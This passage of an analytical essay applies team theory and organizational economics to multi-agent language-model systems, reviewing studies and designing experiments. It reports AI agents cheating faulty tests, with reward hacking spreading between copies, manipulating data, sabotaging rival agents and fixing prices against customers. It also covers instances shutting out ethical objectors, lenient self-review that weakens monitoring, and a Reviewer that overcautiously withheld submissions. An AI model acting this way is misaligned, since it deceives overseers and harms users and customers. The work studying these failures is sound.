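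The coder apparently lacked information about the constraint. The colleague probably had it, since its own work accounted for misinformation, so its mistake looks more like an oversight. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a ticket without comparing it with their own work.

In another run, one instance wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation among the program's goals, while another wrote ranking code that promoted it. The code gave each article a priority equal to 0.7 times its misinformation score plus 0.3 times the model's confidence, then recommended the articles with the highest priority. Misinformation made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a lone instance on the same task. The organization's recommendations attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the lone instance's.

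The coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for, in which case a fuller ticket could have prevented the mistake. Ranking articles by how likely they are to be false makes sense in a tool that orders articles for human fact-checkers to read. The formula also contains no term for views. A coder who cared about views and disregarded the ethical goal would presumably have used the predicted number of views, which the task required the program to produce.

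Language models acting as managers often write incomplete instructions. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing prompts for other agents. The models sometimes left out background that several roles needed, apparently because it did not belong to any one role's task. A company-wide constraint is this kind of background.

A manager could also leave out a constraint because it gives more weight to the business goal. One way to check is to see what else it omits. A manager that loses track of what others need should also omit harmless details, such as a file format or the name of a shared folder. If it reliably passes those on and drops only the constraints that would reduce views, its own priorities become a more likely explanation.

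### Objectors who stopped receiving emails

The consultancy's transcripts are harder to explain by missing information. Some instances emailed ethical objections to their colleagues. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shen et al. report that instances that had not considered ethics ignored these emails or left the objectors out of later conversations. The instances that continued had received the objection. They seem to have preferred a finished proposal to no proposal, while the objectors preferred no proposal.

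Information about the ethical problem also reached the final document in the lending task. One organization proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that they would refinance every 18 months. It also recommended keeping records that would help the bank defend the plan to regulators. The communication director could hardly have written that recommendation without knowing that the plan was open to objection.

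Still, cutting off an objector does not prove that the roles had different goals. A web searcher that refuses to search has little more to contribute, so a colleague trying to finish the work might stop writing to it, as it would with a broken search tool. Shen and colleagues also point to helpfulness, since models learn to accommodate requests and ordinary instances often responded to a harmful suggestion by adding caveats. If every instance does this whatever its job, the organization has an ethical problem that its roles did not create.

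Chance could produce a similar pattern. Suppose an instance refuses a certain request half the time, whatever its role. In an organization of eight, if the proposal goes ahead whenever at least one instance is willing to write it, all eight have to refuse to stop it. If their choices are independent, the organization refuses only 0.4% of the time, although each member is as likely to refuse as a lone instance. The difference in this case comes from the rule that combines their choices. If any single refusal stopped the work, the organization would almost always refuse.

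This cannot be the whole explanation, since refusals account for only about 22% of the ethics gap. Comparing runs would help show whether chance or the job decides who objects, because objections should keep coming from the same jobs only if the jobs matter. Shen and colleagues observed that instances with narrow tasks, such as web searches and financial projections, tended to carry on while others considered the whole problem, which suggests that the jobs mattered. However, these instances may also have seen the least of the problem, so they could have stayed silent because they lacked information.

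### Crossing role with context

Telling missing information from differing goals requires an experiment that changes roles and contexts independently. Suppose the warehouse client asks the firm to treat any site on a flood plain as costing $100,000 more than its price. The cost analyst recommends a flood-plain site that is $60,000 cheaper than the best dry one. This is a mistake, because by the client's measure the site costs $40,000 more than the dry one.

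The first step is to keep the analyst's role prompt and supply the full context, including the client's request. In the earlier notation, this changes the context c but not the role prompt r. The comparison is cleaner if the other group of analysts reads the same documents with only the sentence about flood plains removed. Otherwise, the length of the documents or something else in them might change the recommendations.

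One then keeps the full context and replaces the analyst's role prompt with the reviewer's, which changes r but not c. Both instances must choose between the same sites, because if the analyst writes an estimate while the reviewer comments on one, their answers will differ due to the different tasks. A third version with no role prompt would show whether the analyst or the reviewer departs from the model's usual choice.

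| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The analyst chooses the dry site once it has the client's sentence | It lacked information |
| Every role chooses the flood-plain site even with the sentence | The model overlooks or undervalues the rule, whatever its role |
| With the same full context, the analyst chooses the flood-plain site and the reviewer the dry one | The role changes the instance's goal, its attention or its expectations about others |
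| The roles choose differently even when neither has the sentence | The role changes what the instance assumes or values without being told |

More than one result can hold at once. For example, supplying the sentence might reduce the analyst's error rate from 90% to 30%, while the reviewer's is only 5%. Missing information would then explain most of the analyst's mistakes, and a smaller share would depend on the role.

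### Why the full context may not settle the question

Two instances that both have the full context may still differ for reasons unrelated to their goals. A role prompt also tells an instance what to look for. An analyst looking for building costs may miss a sentence about flood plains on page 31 that a reviewer looking for problems notices. In Park and colleagues' experiments, even an instance working alone had trouble finding facts in long documents, so an instance may not use a rule that is in its context.

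Pointing out the rule could help when an instance has overlooked it, just as Heng's single authoritative sentence helped when a fact was missing. If an analyst repeats the rule correctly and then breaks it, inattention is an unlikely explanation. But a reminder also suggests that the owner considers the rule important. An analyst that cared little about floods might obey for that reason, and experimenters would then wrongly attribute its earlier choice to inattention.

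Varying the stakes avoids this problem. Suppose one analyst notices the client's sentence 70% of the time and then gives it full weight. A second analyst always notices it but treats a flood plain as costing only $40,000 extra. The table shows how often each would choose the flood-plain site.

| Saving from the flood-plain site | Analyst that sometimes overlooks the rule | Analyst that undervalues the rule |
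|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 30% | 0% |
| $60,000 | 30% | 100% |
| $120,000 | 100% | 100% |

The inattentive analyst errs equally often whether the saving is $20,000 or $60,000, because it errs only when it has not seen the rule. The analyst that undervalues the rule never errs when the saving is small and always errs when it is between $40,000 and $100,000. Real instances would switch less abruptly, and one instance could have both problems, but a series of choices could still distinguish the two problems. At a saving of $120,000, the flood-plain site is the right choice, so that case does not distinguish the two analysts.

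An instance may also ignore a rule because it expects another instance to apply it. Ma and colleagues list this risk as responsibility diffusion, where several agents each leave a check to another. In a team, leaving a check to another member is sometimes correct. If the analyst and the reviewer each added $100,000 to the cost of the flood-plain site, they would reject it even when it was $150,000 cheaper than the dry one. The best rules have exactly one of them add the charge. An analyst that leaves it out may therefore share the client's objective and be wrong only about the reviewer's job. Each instance in the experiment should be told that nobody will adjust its choice afterwards.

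### Experiments that come close

No published study appears to have run this full crossing on a company-wide constraint. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes close to holding the task fixed while changing the role. In two of its scenarios, an agent analyses experimental data, checks whether the results meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when their role was to help prepare a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was to help prepare an application to renew a research grant.

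The agents could take almost the same actions in both scenarios, so a lack of ability or access does not easily explain the difference. But the scenarios also suggest different consequences for failing and different people to answer to. A model might care equally about honesty in both but expect the grant application to be inspected more carefully. The result shows that the setting around a task can have a large effect, but not that the job title caused the difference.

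*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying role and information independently. Each team was three instances of one model solving mathematics and science problems. In the version with roles, a Planner divided up the problem, an Executor solved it and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. In the version without roles, all three instances received the same prompt, but the third still decided when to submit. An evaluator that had the solution then accepted the answer or rejected it with a hint.

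Yang and colleagues noticed that deleting the role prompts could also remove information, because the evaluator's feedback reached each instance through a slot in its role prompt. They therefore tested teams without roles both with and without the feedback. In the main comparison, teams with and without roles had the same access to feedback and the same limit on calls to the model.

Deleting the roles did not reduce the accuracy of the first answers. After a wrong first answer, teams without roles were more likely to find the right one, for every combination of model and problem set. This seems to be because the Reviewer often withheld approval, so teams with roles submitted fewer answers and learned less from the evaluator. When Yang and colleagues compared teams that had received equal numbers of verdicts, the difference between those with and without roles was 0.009, too small to distinguish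 from zero.

The researchers then kept the role prompts but forced the team to submit an answer in every round. On 400 problems with one model, the team eventually corrected 61.3% of its wrong first answers, up from 19.8%. The researchers detected no difference between this team and the one without roles. The role had done harm through the Reviewer's control over submissions, which can be explained without assuming that the Reviewer had a goal other than a correct answer. Its prompt told it to approve only complete answers in the right form, and it may have followed that instruction too cautiously.

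Roles and information cannot always be changed separately once a team has started work, because an instance's role affects what it does, and its actions affect what it and its colleagues learn next. In the consultancy, an instance that stops emailing an objector will also stop receiving whatever else the objector finds. By the end of the job, it may lack information, but only because it chose to stop emailing.

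An experimenter can avoid this problem by copying an instance's context at the moment of decision and changing only its role prompt. For example, the experimenter could give an instance in the reviewer's role the emails that a financial analyst instance had received just before it dropped an objector from its recipients, and see whom the reviewer writes to next. Any earlier messages in which the instance named its own job would need to be removed. This tests the role's effect on one decision but not on the conversation leading up to it, so running whole conversations is also useful.

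### When a role conflicts with another instruction

An instance that has read and understood a rule may still have to decide which of two instructions to follow. In *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each agent has a system instruction that sets its role and constraints and should take priority over requests from users or other agents. Wan and colleagues measured how well agents kept to their roles by scoring whether they pursued the right goal, stayed in character, kept within their knowledge and obeyed explicit constraints. The scores fell when the system instruction and a user's request conflicted, although the models' general abilities remained intact.

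Both instructions were in the context, so missing information cannot explain the fall. To find the cause, Wan and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. They compared the heads' activity on matched prompts with and without a conflict. The heads that changed most were mostly in the middle of the network, around layers 19 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B and 18 to 22 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training only those layers to follow the higher-priority instruction improved one multi-agent system's accuracy on medical questions by 5.6%.

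These are small models, and a change in attention does not reveal what a model values. But the method could help with the flood-plain example. If the client's sentence barely changed the analyst's internal activity, the analyst probably overlooked it. If the activity changed as it does in other conflicts between instructions, and the analyst still chose the cheaper site, it more likely registered the rule but prioritized something else.

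The priority of instructions may also explain why instances at the AI consultancy ignored objections. An instance gets its job from its role prompt and objections from colleagues' emails. If it has learned to put system instructions above messages from other agents, it might carry on with its projections for that reason alone, even if it would have raised the same objection in the colleague's place.

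The crossing should therefore also vary where the rule appears. The same wording about the flood plain could appear in the analyst's role prompt, the client's request or the reviewer's email, depending on the version. If the analyst follows the rule in its role prompt but not in the email, the owner should put company-wide rules in every role prompt before concluding that the analyst gives floods too little weight. If the analyst undervalues the rule wherever it appears, while a reviewer with the same text gives it full weight, that would be much better evidence that their roles have given them different goals.

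## When instances agree with each other but not with their principal

An owner who tested each role in each context might find that the analyst and the reviewer treat floods identically, and that both give them too little weight. The two would then share an objective, but not the client's. Team theory assumes that the payoff is the organization's own, but its theorems would still hold for a different payoff.

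### The cost of a shared bias

In the warehouse example, suppose both instances favour larger buildings, perhaps because their training text praises ambitious plans. Each aims for both chapters to recommend 500 square metres more than their evidence supports, and still aims for the chapters to match. Their best rules are then the ordinary team's rules with 0.5 (500 square metres) added to each size. The owner's expected loss rises by 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, from 0.80 to 1.30 if the instances share all their evidence and from 1.33 to 1.83 if they exchange no messages. If two instances know all the evidence but are completely selfish, the loss rises by only 0.09.

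A shared bias is also harder to notice than selfishness. It shifts both chapters by the same amount, so they contradict each other no more than before. The instances still report truthfully to each other and care equally about errors in either chapter, so a test for own-role bias would not detect it. If the owner set the sizes from their reports, both instances would have a reason to exaggerate in the same direction, and their reports would seem to confirm each other.

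### Biases that appear only in groups

A group can have a bias that its members do not show alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a naming game among copies of one model. Two randomly chosen members meet, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each member remembers only its last five meetings and tries to maximize its own points. The whole group nearly always settles on one word, although nobody asks it to.

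The researchers tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model, on eleven pairs of words that have social meanings, such as "man" and "woman". To study large groups with less computation, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then simulated groups using those probabilities. They compared a single copy's first choice, when its memory was empty, with the word that groups of 24 copies settled on in 1,000 runs.

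Some groups magnified the preference of single copies, some reversed it, and others developed a preference where single copies had none. For example, one copy of Llama prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Copies of GPT-4o begin with no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" 59.9% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72.0% of the time, and groups of 100 did so 98.1% of the time. Practically every group of 1,000 settled on "African".

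The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Single copies of Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

In a small group, a few lucky early matches can put one word into most members' memories. Luck averages out in a large group, so the result depends more on how the model responds to a memory that contains both words. A test of one copy with an empty memory does not measure that response.

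Flint and colleagues distinguish the collective bias they describe from misalignment with human values. The members score equally well whichever word they settle on, and no outsider cares which one they choose. But if a principal did care, the instances could coordinate perfectly and still choose the wrong word every time. A trial with three instances would also be a poor guide to what a thousand would do.

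### Cheating that spreads between copies

The naming game has no rule against either word. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether groups would adopt behaviour that their instructions forbid, in 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited code written specially for the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

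Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On a different problem, none of 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

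If all the agents had started with the goal of passing the tests by any means, we would expect most of them to cheat without an example to copy. The following results, from several experiments with the same model, help show whether the agents cheated because they had this goal or because they imitated others.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No record, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
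| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 96% |

Agents with an empty record rarely cheated, which counts against a prior goal of cheating. But imitation cannot explain the 44% cheating rate among agents given one sentence about how the check worked, because they had nobody to imitate. The copies apparently shared a readiness to do whatever the check would accept, which affected their behaviour only when something in their context triggered it.

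Vaid suggests that the record could have this effect in two ways. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance when they explained their choice. They may also learn a method from the cheat, since it passes while every correct solution fails. Many agents copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected, which permission alone would not explain.

The effect mostly stayed in the conversation where it began. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A lasting goal in the model's weights would have been present in the fresh agents too, whatever the notes contained.

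When an honest teammate warned agents about the faulty test and named the rule, the warning helped much more if the system had not yet accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it had been accepted. Unlike the other models' agents, all 84 Claude Opus 5.5 agents that could see an accepted cheat reported the faulty test. So a disposition that every copy shares can also protect the principal.

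### A manager with the shopkeeper's weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent called Claudius that ran small but real shops in the company's offices, where staff kept trying to talk it into bargains. In the project's second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model and was meant to set targets and stop Claudius from giving away so much. Cash sounded strict, and in one message it required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned margins below 50%.

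Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash, the chief executive, refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The shops started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. Better research tools and a rule that Claudius must check prices and delivery times seem to have helped more.

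The two agents also shared a gap in their knowledge. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a US law of 1958 forbids. Cash cancelled the plan as soon as an employee mentioned the law. The refunds are harder to explain by missing information, since an agent with revenue targets presumably knows that refunds cost money. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the agents' problems, and finds it unsurprising that Cash shared Claudius's blind spots, since they were the same model.

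The role changed how the chief executive talked more than what it approved. However, Anthropic did not try a chief executive that ran on another company's model, so we cannot tell from the project how much of the leniency came from sharing a model. A third agent, which made custom clothing and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division between that agent's job and Claudius's.

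### Agreements that leave the users out

Instances with conflicting instructions can also make agreements that their users never approved. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one Claude model each had to convert the same program to a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They soon sabotaged one another by disabling accounts and running scripts that stopped rival processes.

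With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Across the models tested, agents in many of the successful truces removed their malicious code and asked a human to intervene, which is probably what their users would have wanted. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The agent working in Rust had proposed measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust, so it was still pursuing its own goal when it made the agreement.

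Anthropic also had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. The agents cooperated at the customers' expense. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's public prices to the penny when they didn't.

### How leniently models judge their own work

Many organizations use one instance to review another's work. If both run on the same model, the reviewer may favour the work or make the same mistake as the writer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed code without being told who had written it. For each model, the test included 109 wrong programs it had written, each paired with a correct program it had written for the same request.

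| Reviewer | Accepted its own wrong code | Accepted other models' wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four models showed no clear difference. The GPT models also rejected only 14–34% of their own correct code, against 45–61% of other models' correct code, so they were more lenient toward their own code whether it was right or wrong. One possible reason is that a writer and a reviewer with the same weights interpret an ambiguous request the same way. The reviewer would then approve code that another model would reject, even without favoring its own code.

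Leniency also appears when a program can check every criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failed outputs and those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 did so about 20 times as often for its own outputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 1.8 times. Two of the twelve judges had ratios slightly below 1. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because its verdicts were 97% accurate. It can rarely have passed other models' failures, so even a modest number of errors about its own work would produce a large ratio.

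Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this apparent favouritism comes from uncertainty. A model that could not answer a question may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer to it. They compared a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The models were mostly older ones, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o. A missed mistake does the owner of a firm the same damage whether both instances failed to recognize it or the reviewer excused it.

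Familiar wording may account for some of the remaining agreement. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four older model families gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. The estimated effect shrank by 61% once the analysis controlled for how predictable each judge found the text.

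Models seem to show little favouritism towards copies merely because they are copies. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated the risk or correctness of actions. They were often much more lenient when they rated an action in the conversation where they had taken it than when they saw the same action in a new context. But telling them in a new context that they had written something usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of 10. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed its rating by less than 0.2 points, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that two coding agents did not rate their own company's code more highly. The consulting firm's reviewer starts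 in its own context, so it should avoid the strongest of these effects.

One copy of a model may miss the same errors as another. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. When two reviews came from the writer's model, both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37–46% when the reviews came from different models. Two reviews by the writer's model together found 42.7% of all the planted errors, while one by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from that model's skill as from its being different.

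Using a different model as the reviewer can also do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude Opus 4.7's failing programs and broke 13 that worked. When the models reviewed their own programs, Claude fixed 3 and broke 3, and GPT-5.5 fixed 21 and broke 6.

### Telling a common disposition from a common goal

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation, whereas an instance with a goal changes its response when a different one would serve the goal better. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their separate code branches the same name. They had the same disposition, but nothing suggests that using that name was a goal for all of them.

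One sign of a common goal is that instances find another way to reach it when the first is blocked. Refunds and credits rose as the shopkeeper and its manager gave fewer discounts, which may be an example of this. It may also be that customers who could no longer get discounts started asking for refunds, and the agents kept saying yes. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the customers' requests the same, forbidding discounts, and checking whether the agents begin to offer refunds nobody requested.

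Team theory suggests another test, because members who pursue a common goal adjust to what the others do. Suppose the warehouse client will build the average of the two recommended sizes, and both instances usually recommend 500 square metres too much. The experimenter tells the analyst that someone has already removed the excess from the searcher's figure. An analyst that overestimates out of habit will still recommend 500 too much, but one whose objective is for the client to build 500 too much has a reason to raise its own excess to as much as 1,000, because the average excess would otherwise fall to 250.

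The same goal should also appear in new contexts and roles, even when pursuing it makes the instance's own job harder. The cheating in Vaid's experiments mostly failed this test, as did the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. They conclude that monitors can fail in ways that resemble collusion without any plan to collude. A model that wanted to protect its copies should have responded more strongly when told whose work it was judging.

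Instances may also agree on a wrong answer because they have not combined what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents facts that together favoured one option, but the facts that all four agents had favoured another. Single agents with all the facts were nearly always right, but groups chose the better option only 17–36% of the time for most models and about 85% of the time for Mythos 5. This is another reason to give every instance the full context in such tests.

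Even if the instances clearly share a goal, it may or may not be the owner's. To find out, the owner has to make some of the same choices before seeing what the instances chose. If all four instances would send a report with a 15% chance of a serious mistake, but the owner would hold back any report with a chance above 5%, the instances' agreement is no reason to trust their judgment about when a report is ready.

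## Which organizational designs follow

Economists have studied organizations whose members share a goal, organizations whose members do not, and panels whose members make the same mistakes. Each case suits a different design, so the owner of the consulting firm should work out which case applies before choosing one.

### Dividing knowledge in a true team

If the instances share the owner's objective, bonuses and honesty checks use resources without any benefit. A reviewer may still be worth having, since it can catch honest mistakes. But the computation that an honesty check would use is better used for messages. In the warehouse example, a single one-way message lowered the expected loss by 0.27.

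The owner still has to decide who learns what. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a *knowledge hierarchy*, in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others on to specialists. Few people then need the rarer knowledge, but everyone spends some time handing problems over. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out in advance who can solve a given problem.

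Copies of one model have the same general knowledge from training, so a firm only needs to divide the material in their contexts. Unlike a person, who remembers some of a manual the next day, a new instance has to read every page again. Suppose clients send the firm 100 questions, and a new instance handles each. A 10-page guide is enough to answer 80 of them, while the other 20 also require a 100-page manual. If every instance reads both documents, they read 11,000 pages in total. If the instances read only the guide and pass the 20 hard questions to specialists, who read both documents and a five-page handover note, the total is 1,000 + 20 × 115 = 3,300 pages. This hierarchy reduces the total whenever the guide is enough to answer more than 13 of the 100 questions.

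The same arithmetic shows when a third layer is worthwhile. Suppose a middle layer reads the guide, the handover note and the 30 most useful pages of the manual. It reads 45 pages for each of the 20 hard questions, or 900 in total, and saves 115 pages for each question it answers. It therefore reduces the total reading only if it answers at least 8 of the 20.

All this assumes that an instance can tell when a question is too hard for it. If the instances with the guide tried to answer half of the hard questions themselves, the firm would save another 1,150 pages but might send out ten wrong answers. Heng's experiments suggest this risk is real, since Claude Haiku 5.5 usually answered confidently when the deciding fact was missing. For human organizations, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that the small empirical literature has so far confirmed many of the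 theory's main implications.

### Common codes and translators

A handover note is useful only if the specialist understands it. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, analyse how an organization should choose its technical language. In their model, a salesman finds out what a client needs and describes it to an engineer with one word from a limited vocabulary. Each word covers a set of possible problems, and the larger the set, the longer the engineer takes to work out which one the client has.

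The best code has precise words for frequent problems and vague words for unusual ones. Suppose 60% of the problems with warehouse sites are floods, 20% are poor roads and 20% are ownership disputes, and the web searcher can use only two words. If one word means floods and the other covers the other two problems, the analyst has to consider 1.4 possibilities on average. If floods share a word with poor roads, the average is 1.8.

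Now suppose another searcher and analyst handle city sites, where 60% of the problems are ownership disputes and the other two kinds make up 20% each. With its own code, this pair also has an average of 1.4. If the two pairs handle equal numbers of sites and adopt one common code, their lowest possible average is 1.6. The common code lets a busy pair pass work to an idle one. A manager who translated between the pairs would let them help each other without a common code, but the firm would have to run another instance.

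Crémer and colleagues show that a common code is best when vague messages take little work to interpret. When they take more work, a translator is best, provided the translator does not cost too much. When they take a great deal of work, the groups should keep separate codes and not collaborate. In the basic model, it is never best for someone who deals with two groups to use partly different codes with them, because that person can learn only so many words, and every word reserved for one group leaves fewer for the other.

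Vocabulary probably doesn't limit language models, since they know far more words than they need for this. The length of a summary and the space in a prompt for definitions matter more. Copies also start with many of the same conventions, so establishing a common code takes little effort. Since common codes and translators are substitutes in the model, a firm staffed by copies should need fewer managers whose main job is to pass messages along.

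But a familiar word can mean different things to different members without anyone noticing. In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues cite an investigation that found several misunderstandings, including that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" while Army pilots did not. At the consulting firm, the analyst might use "cost" for the price of a site while the reviewer also includes the client's charge for flood plains. Putting the same definition of "cost" in both prompts would solve the problem.

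### When the members should be alike

The owner also has to choose between copies of one model and a mixture of models. *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?* (Prat 1998, revised 2002) treats this as a problem in team theory. A manager fills several jobs with agents of various types, and an agent's type determines what it observes and how much it costs to hire.

Prat proves that if the members' actions are complements, some best team consists entirely of one type. If the actions are substitutes, meaning that more of one member's action makes more of another's less worthwhile, some best team has at least two types, provided that the payoff is concave and no single type makes a uniquely best uniform team. Prat's proof does not require the quadratic payoffs and normally distributed information of Crémer's 1990 result about shared evidence.

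The result depends on how members' mistakes combine. When two chapters have to match, the same mistake in both does less harm than a different mistake in each. Two instances looking for faults in a report do better if they miss different faults. If each finds 60% of the faults, together they find 84% if their errors are independent, but still only 60% if they both find the same ones. Prat's examples are armies, which train their officers in a few schools so that they will react alike, and university departments, which avoid hiring only their own graduates.

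This suggests using copies of one model for chapters that must agree, and different models or different documents for finding sites and faults. However, Prat's main theorem assumes that the jobs are interchangeable, so the payoff depends on which actions the members take but not on who takes them. Two reviewers of the same report roughly meet this condition, but a cost analyst and a web searcher do not. Prat notes that differences between jobs favour hiring different types.

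### Assigning tasks or letting instances choose

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a model should choose their own tasks. Each team had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 and had to write 20 short functions for a program. In one condition, a separate program assigned the functions before work began. In the other, the copies claimed functions themselves and exchanged messages about who would do what.

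The researchers also varied how many functions depended on earlier ones. They compared the teams' speed with Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for the greatest possible gain from adding workers. If a share *p* of the work can go on in parallel, *s* workers can finish at most

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. With five workers, this limit is about 3.6 when *p* is 0.9, 1.7 when *p* is 0.5, and 1.2 when *p* is 0.2. The formula leaves out the cost of coordination, so real teams should usually do worse. When tasks were assigned in advance and 18 of the 20 functions were independent, the median team was 2.19 times as fast as a single copy. Teams gained almost nothing when 16 functions formed a chain.

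The table compares the two ways of dividing the work across all the tasks.

| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Copies choose their tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a single copy | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay caused by the slowest copy, in seconds | 2.64 | 1.42 |

So the typical team that chose its own tasks took longer than one copy working alone. Its members edited the same file at the same time, replaced one another's finished work, or started functions before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three copies of Gemini all claimed the same function in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places, another to three, and the other to an unstated number. The copies also sent many messages that did not advance the work, including congratulations to a busy copy.

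These figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers repeated runs that exceeded the limit on rounds. This happened 91 times when copies chose their own tasks and never when the program assigned them. One advantage of choosing was that copies could take over unfinished work from a slow copy.

Nothing in the set-up gave the copies opposing goals. One would expect identical instances without labels to claim the same function, so these losses look like a team's problem with information and rules. But the program that assigned the tasks already had the dependencies between them. A manager instance would have to work these out and could make mistakes, so the study measures the value of a good assignment, not of a manager. An owner who knows the tasks in advance can put the assignments in the role prompts and let idle instances take over only when another is stuck.

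On the most serial tasks, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single copy and finished only 1.13 times as fast. For such tasks, a single copy may be better value than a team, even one whose members fully share an objective.

### Making each role count the whole result

If roles have given the instances different goals, the owner can change who decides or what counts as success for each role. As Alonso and colleagues showed, instances with a slight bias toward their own role should make their own decisions, while a manager should decide if the bias is large and the chapters must match closely.

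In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looks for pay rules that would make self-interested managers behave like a team. One is an ordinary wage, which a manager receives only for making the right decision. This works, but the head of the organization has to know what the right decision was. Another rule gives every manager a fixed salary plus a share of the organization's total profit. The head then needs to know only the total, and a manager can earn more only by increasing it. However, one manager's bad decision lowers everyone's pay.

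Groves's own scheme pays each manager their own unit's profit, plus the profit the head expects the other units to make, minus a fixed charge. The head calculates this expectation from the managers' reports. Groves proves that if the others report truthfully and make the best decisions, each manager earns most by doing the same.

In the warehouse example, if the manager sets both sizes, the analyst can cut the loss on its own chapter from 0.20 to 0.10 by reporting 1.5 when the cost evidence supports 1. Under Groves's scheme, the analyst's score also includes the loss the manager expects on the searcher's chapter. Exaggerating raises that loss from 0.20 to 0.45, so the total counted against the analyst rises from 0.40 to 0.55. The manager can calculate the 0.45 from the searcher's report and the two sizes, without knowing whether the analyst told the truth.

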